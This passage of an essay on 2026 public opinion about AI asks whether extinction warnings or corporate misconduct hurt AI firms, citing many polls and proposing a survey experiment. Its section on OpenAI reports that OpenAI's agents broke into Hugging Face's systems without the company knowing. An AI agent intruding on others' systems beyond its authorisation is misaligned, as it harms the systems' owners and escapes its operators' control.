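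*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, though the exact numbers depended on the wording. In June, Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and only 9% were more excited. In March, Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 34% said AI would do more good than harm.

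None of this separates fear of the technology from dislike of the firms. People who distrust OpenAI will expect its products to do harm, and people who fear its products will probably think less of OpenAI.

### Did the warnings turn people against AI?

In an NBC News poll of registered voters, 26% felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. Only the Democratic Party and Iran did worse. Blaze Media's March 2026 column *AI's PR is in the toilet* blames science fiction, fear for jobs, floods of low-quality AI content and distrust of big companies. It also blames the warnings of Musk, Amodei and Hinton, and compares the situation to Russian roulette run by people who also want the public's trust.

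If that is right, the warnings are bad advertising, at least to voters. Polling over time gives the theory only a little support. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The extinction statement came out in 2023, but that was also ChatGPT's first full year. The share has since stayed between 50% and 52%, even though executives have continued to give warnings.

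Quinnipiac found that the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. The share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. Gallup also found that attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. Fear for jobs seems a more likely cause than fear of extinction, although executives had also been warning about job losses.

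September 2026 is a better test because the warnings were unusually prominent. Coxon resigned, Hubinger gave his estimate and Amodei called for a slowdown within five days. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies asking for a slowdown. People had also had two months to hear about the attack on Hugging Face. Three pollsters, including Navigator Research in *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), asked the same question both earlier in 2026 and after some of these events.

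| View of AI | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does more harm than good (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% in September |
| Has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% in September |
| Unfavourable (Navigator) | 51% in September | 45% in early October |

The Reuters/Ipsos poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 4 points, so the 3-point rise is weak evidence of a real change. Navigator's figures moved the other way. Together, the polls don't clearly show that a month of frightening news turned Americans further against AI. Perhaps most of them had already made up their minds, or perhaps some came to think more highly of an industry whose leaders were asking for restraint.

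In August, Amodei wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" whose causes went back decades, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers, as Poll Shows Massive Distrust*. He said people always suspect that companies and governments are finding some new way to cheat them. He has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame his own warnings. But CBS News found in May that large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power and replace workers, which suggests he is at least partly right.

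### Extinction comes low on the list

In October, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked 2,545 Americans about several possible harms. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share who saw a high risk of each:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- the loss of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions: 62%
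- greater economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

Extinction came last, but a third of the country is a large share, and other questions produce higher numbers. In September 73% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That question is easier to agree with, since a person can sensibly be somewhat concerned about a 1% chance of dying. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey in which 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

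Even people who worry about catastrophe tend to fear people misusing AI more than a machine escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* but said his main worry was losing his job to a self-driving truck.

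The ABC poll also counts against the theory that warnings of danger make AI sound powerful and therefore useful. Only 20% of Americans saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, and 38% saw little or no chance. More people expect AI to be deadly than expect it to help much at work. Investors may reason differently, but the public doesn't seem to infer from talk of extinction that AI must be very useful.

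### What Hoes and Gilardi measured

The best experiments on this subject tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society (such as bias), or its possible benefits.

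Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is fairly strong evidence against the complaint that such warnings distract ordinary readers from immediate harms. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time to pass laws.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured concern about harms, not admiration for firms. A participant could have finished the survey both more afraid of AI and more impressed by OpenAI, just as an investor might pay more for a firm if its warning convinces him that its technology works. The headlines about immediate harms also weren't accusations of misconduct, since a system can be biased even if its makers were honest and took reasonable care. The experiments therefore compared two kinds of danger,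 and they don't show whether a campaigner should talk about danger or about broken promises.

### Fear and support for restrictions

A frightened or angry voter can hurt an AI firm by supporting laws that restrict it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who thought AI was risky were more likely to say that it needed regulation. Whether they trusted technology firms made no significant difference to this view.

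They also showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or firms, and worked at either the national or the international level. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. The preference was strongest among those who thought AI risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally.

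*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2023 American survey, people who thought AI was risky were more likely to support slowing down AI or banning advanced forms of it. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures.

The two studies may disagree because their questions differed. Almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation", including someone who trusts Google and expects it to help write the rules. A ban is a stronger measure, and people who trust the companies have less reason to want one. In both studies, fear of the technology was associated with support for rules, while distrust of the companies was in only one. That is the best evidence that fear damages firms politically, but it is only a correlation, because people were not randomly assigned to be afraid.

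Americans also want the companies to slow down rather than close. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that very few wanted to stop AI altogether, because most thought the country needed it to compete and hoped for medical discoveries. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and a large firm could operate under such standards.

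### Which firms do people dislike?

Warnings do not seem to give executives prestige with the public, since the ones who warn most are not the most popular. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives net ratings (the share of positive views minus the share of negative ones) from a May poll of 1,566 registered voters. Nadella, who had said he was not at all worried about human-level AI, had the best rating at −3. Amodei was at −33, Altman at −51 and Zuckerberg at −66.

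That doesn't show that reassurance works, since Zuckerberg also dislikes talk of doom and did worst. The ratings seem to follow the companies' other products. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had positive ratings averaging 20 points, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had negative ratings of 20 to 42 points. Russell Brandom of TechCrunch, whom Common Dreams quotes, thinks people are judging AI by their experience of social media. That would be a kind of damage from misconduct, but the misconduct happened before most people had heard of large language models, and some of the firms it damaged had no part in it.

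Veleonis sells advice on public opinion, so it has a reason to make the problem sound serious. But British results are consistent with its findings. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* describes a survey in which 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies. Tobacco and gambling companies had the worst ratings.

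Stigma makes people avoid a firm as well as dislike it, so a firm that most people dislike isn't necessarily stigmatized. In the British survey, daily AI users were the only group more likely to like AI companies than dislike them, by 41% to 34%. Among people who never use AI, 76% had an unfavourable view of the companies. YouGov concludes that people come to like the companies as they use AI more, but people who dislike the companies may choose not to use it.

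Public opposition to data centres is already causing problems for AI firms, and it has little to do with superintelligence or broken promises. AI needs enormous data centres, and in October 72% of Americans opposed building a new one in their own community, according to The Pulse of NH. In the Veleonis poll, a third of voters said they would oppose a nearby project whatever the details, and half mentioned electricity, water or other environmental concerns. A county board can refuse permission for a data centre without taking a view on whether AI threatens humanity.

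### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI didn't know until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI was also late to disclose the breach of a Medicare portal. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face, so it is mostly evidence that the technology is dangerous, along with some evidence of carelessness. The late disclosure is closer to what disgraced the cigarette companies, because a firm chooses when to tell people about a breach.

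Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. That investigation does not appear to be a response to the attack. According to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and it also covered uninvolved firms.

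OpenAI remained welcome at the White House. On 29 September, it and five other companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump to police themselves. Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. If stigma means that politicians stop appearing publicly with a company's founders, OpenAI faced none in Washington two months after the attack.

Investors don't seem to have been frightened off. Bloomberg reported on the same day that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, though investors had yet to pay that price. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue (what subscriptions and contracts would bring in over a year at the current rate) at nearly $70 billion, compared with just over $40 billion in an August report.

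OpenAI's revenue is unlikely to have risen by three-quarters in under seven weeks, so the two reported figures may measure different things, or one may be wrong. If $70 billion is right, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of 20 times its revenue, slightly less than the 22 times that buyers paid for Anthropic in November. If $40 billion is right, it was seeking 35 times. Either way, its leaders evidently didn't think the attack had ruined the company's value.

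OpenAI might have asked for even more without the attack. But the attack led to accusations of carelessness and also showed investors how capable OpenAI's agents were, so we can't use this case to isolate what misconduct costs a firm.

The effect on staff is harder to trace, because September's best-known resignation was from Anthropic and there is no record of the engineers who decided not to apply to OpenAI that autumn.

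OpenAI's reputation had begun to fall before the attack. ACS's *Australians may love genAI, but we don't trust it* reported in June that the company had entered the list of Australia's twenty least trusted companies for the first time, in 19th place, after a survey of 17,310 people. The ranking followed the trial in which Musk questioned OpenAI's motives and integrity, though much else had also happened that quarter. ChatGPT still had 10.5 million Australian users. Michele Levine, who runs the polling firm, said of Google, which was also on the list, that distrust doesn't make everyone leave immediately, but it makes them less forgiving and more willing to leave when a good alternative appears.

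### A boycott and a dropped promise

ChatGPT's users have good alternatives. Early in 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked them to cancel their subscriptions. The organisers objected that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to a political group that supports Trump, and that the immigration authorities were using OpenAI's technology. The campaign grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after the government had punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Many people switched to Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps.

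The year's best-known boycott of an AI firm began because people were angry about what OpenAI and its president had done, not because they feared extinction. This supports the view that a firm's conduct influences customers more than the danger of its technology does. The boycott also shows that such anger may have little effect on the industry as a whole, since a person who leaves ChatGPT for Claude is still paying a firm that is trying to build superintelligence.

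OpenAI could also withstand losing them. Sostav's *Пользователи больше всего довольны Claude* reports that the ChatGPT app reached a billion monthly users worldwide in June. ChatGPT was still American AI users' favourite, although Claude led YouGov's customer satisfaction ranking with 59.3 points to ChatGPT's 53.5.

In the same week as the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's commitment to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, which took effect on 24 February, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This ought to have been unusually damaging, because Anthropic justifies its existence by saying it is more careful than its rivals, and the commitment was a large part of the evidence for that.

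But the damage is hard to find. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May. Coxon must have joined Anthropic about two or three months after it dropped the promise, and he went there because of its reputation for safety. If the dropped promise didn't deter a researcher who worried enough about the danger to give up his shares over it, it can't have done much harm to Anthropic's reputation among less worried engineers.

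Anthropic's case does not show that broken promises are harmless. The company announced the change itself, so no journalist could expose it. Its argument with the Pentagon filled the news and made it look principled. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 6% of American adults were using Claude that month, so few members of the public had a view of Anthropic to revise. A promise in a long policy document probably matters most to employees, officials and researchers, who may remember it after the next accident.

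### Can a firm protect itself by admitting the danger?

A leaked memo in which Altman or Amodei calls superintelligence dangerous would probably not disgrace him, because both have said so in public. Anthropic also disclosed the possibility of human extinction in the document it used to sell its shares. Such openness may protect AI firms from the charge of concealment that did so much harm to cigarette companies, which hid what they knew about the dangers of smoking.

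Warning about superintelligence protects a firm less than it seems to. A firm that gives general warnings can still hide a bad test result, a weak safeguard or a break-in. OpenAI's years of warnings about powerful AI didn't excuse a late disclosure. They may even have made the delay look worse, since a company that understands the danger can't claim it didn't see why people would want to know.

Admitting the danger also invites another accusation. In the Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal law, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If he was unaware of the risk but should have noticed it, he is only negligent. By warning people, an executive proves that he was aware. What critics can accuse him of depends on both what he believes and what he says:

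| What he believes about his product | What he tells the public | The charge if he keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe | It is safe | Negligence, if he should have known better |
| It may kill everyone | It is safe | Deceit, as with tobacco |
| It may kill everyone | It may kill everyone | Recklessness |
| It is safe | It may kill everyone | Deceit, to sell AI |

The executive in the third row can answer that the risk is justifiable. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 10% chance of killing her isn't reckless if she will certainly die without it. Amodei similarly argues that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and that a careful firm will do it more safely. But the patient agrees to the operation, whereas nobody has asked the people whom superintelligence might kill. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too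 slowly.

Amodei's defence also works only if his firm is careful. So if everyone already agrees that AI could be catastrophic, campaigners will gain more from evidence about firms' conduct than from more warnings about the technology.

But the case against the firms' conduct also depends partly on the belief that AI is dangerous. If Seymour is right that the danger is a fantasy, Anthropic's promise to pause would have protected no one, and dropping it put no one at risk. Anyone angry about the promise must already think that powerful AI might do serious harm. A campaigner who accuses the firms of recklessness therefore has to say that their products might be deadly.

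Opinion polls tend to mix fear of the technology with criticism of the companies' conduct. The 73% of Americans who worry that AI companies haven't gone far enough to prevent serious harm are expressing both. The columnist who used the image of Russian roulette also combined them, condemning the executives on the basis of their own warnings, which is the opposite of what a firm would want from an advertisement.

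### How to test the two messages

Researchers could separate the effects of the two messages by randomly assigning participants to four groups and asking them all about the same AI company. Every group would read a neutral description of the company. The first would read nothing else, the second would also read that the company's technology could cause human extinction, the third would also read that the company had broken a safety promise and hidden an accident, and the fourth would read both messages.

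Participants would then say how much they admired the company, how powerful they thought its technology was, and whether they would work for it, buy from it or vote to restrict it. It is important to ask these things separately, because a message could make the company seem both more powerful and less admirable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average admiration on a scale from 0 to 100 came out like this:

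| | No misconduct message | Misconduct message |
|---|---|---|
| No danger message | 50 | 42 |
| Danger message | 53 | 30 |

In this example the danger message on its own raises admiration by 3 points, as the critics fear. The misconduct message lowers it by 8 points when participants have read nothing about danger, and by 23 when they have. The difference between those two effects shows how far the messages depend on each other:

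(30 − 53) − (42 − 50) = −15

If the true difference were zero, each message would work equally well alone, and campaigners could choose either. If it were strongly negative, as here, they would do best to use both. Campaigners who tested only the danger message would wrongly conclude that they should never mention extinction.

Such an experiment needs many people, because a difference between two effects is harder to detect than a single effect. If individual ratings typically vary by about 25 points, researchers would need about 784 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 5 points from one message. To detect a 5-point difference between two effects, they would need four times as many, or 3,136. This is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited an average of 3,600 people for each of their experiments.

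The two messages would have to be equally believable and about equally long, or the test would only show that one was better written. Researchers should also include a group who read about misconduct unrelated to safety, such as overcharging customers. If overcharging did as much damage to a firm as hiding an accident, people would be punishing the dishonesty rather than the danger.

Researchers need to test more than the general public. Students choosing a first job, managers who buy software and legislators' assistants might each react differently, and the firms can survive being disliked by people who were never going to work for them or regulate them. Researchers should also question the same participants again a few weeks later, preferably offering them something real to do, such as signing up for a recruitment event at the company, because many people who tell pollsters they don't trust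 OpenAI still use ChatGPT.
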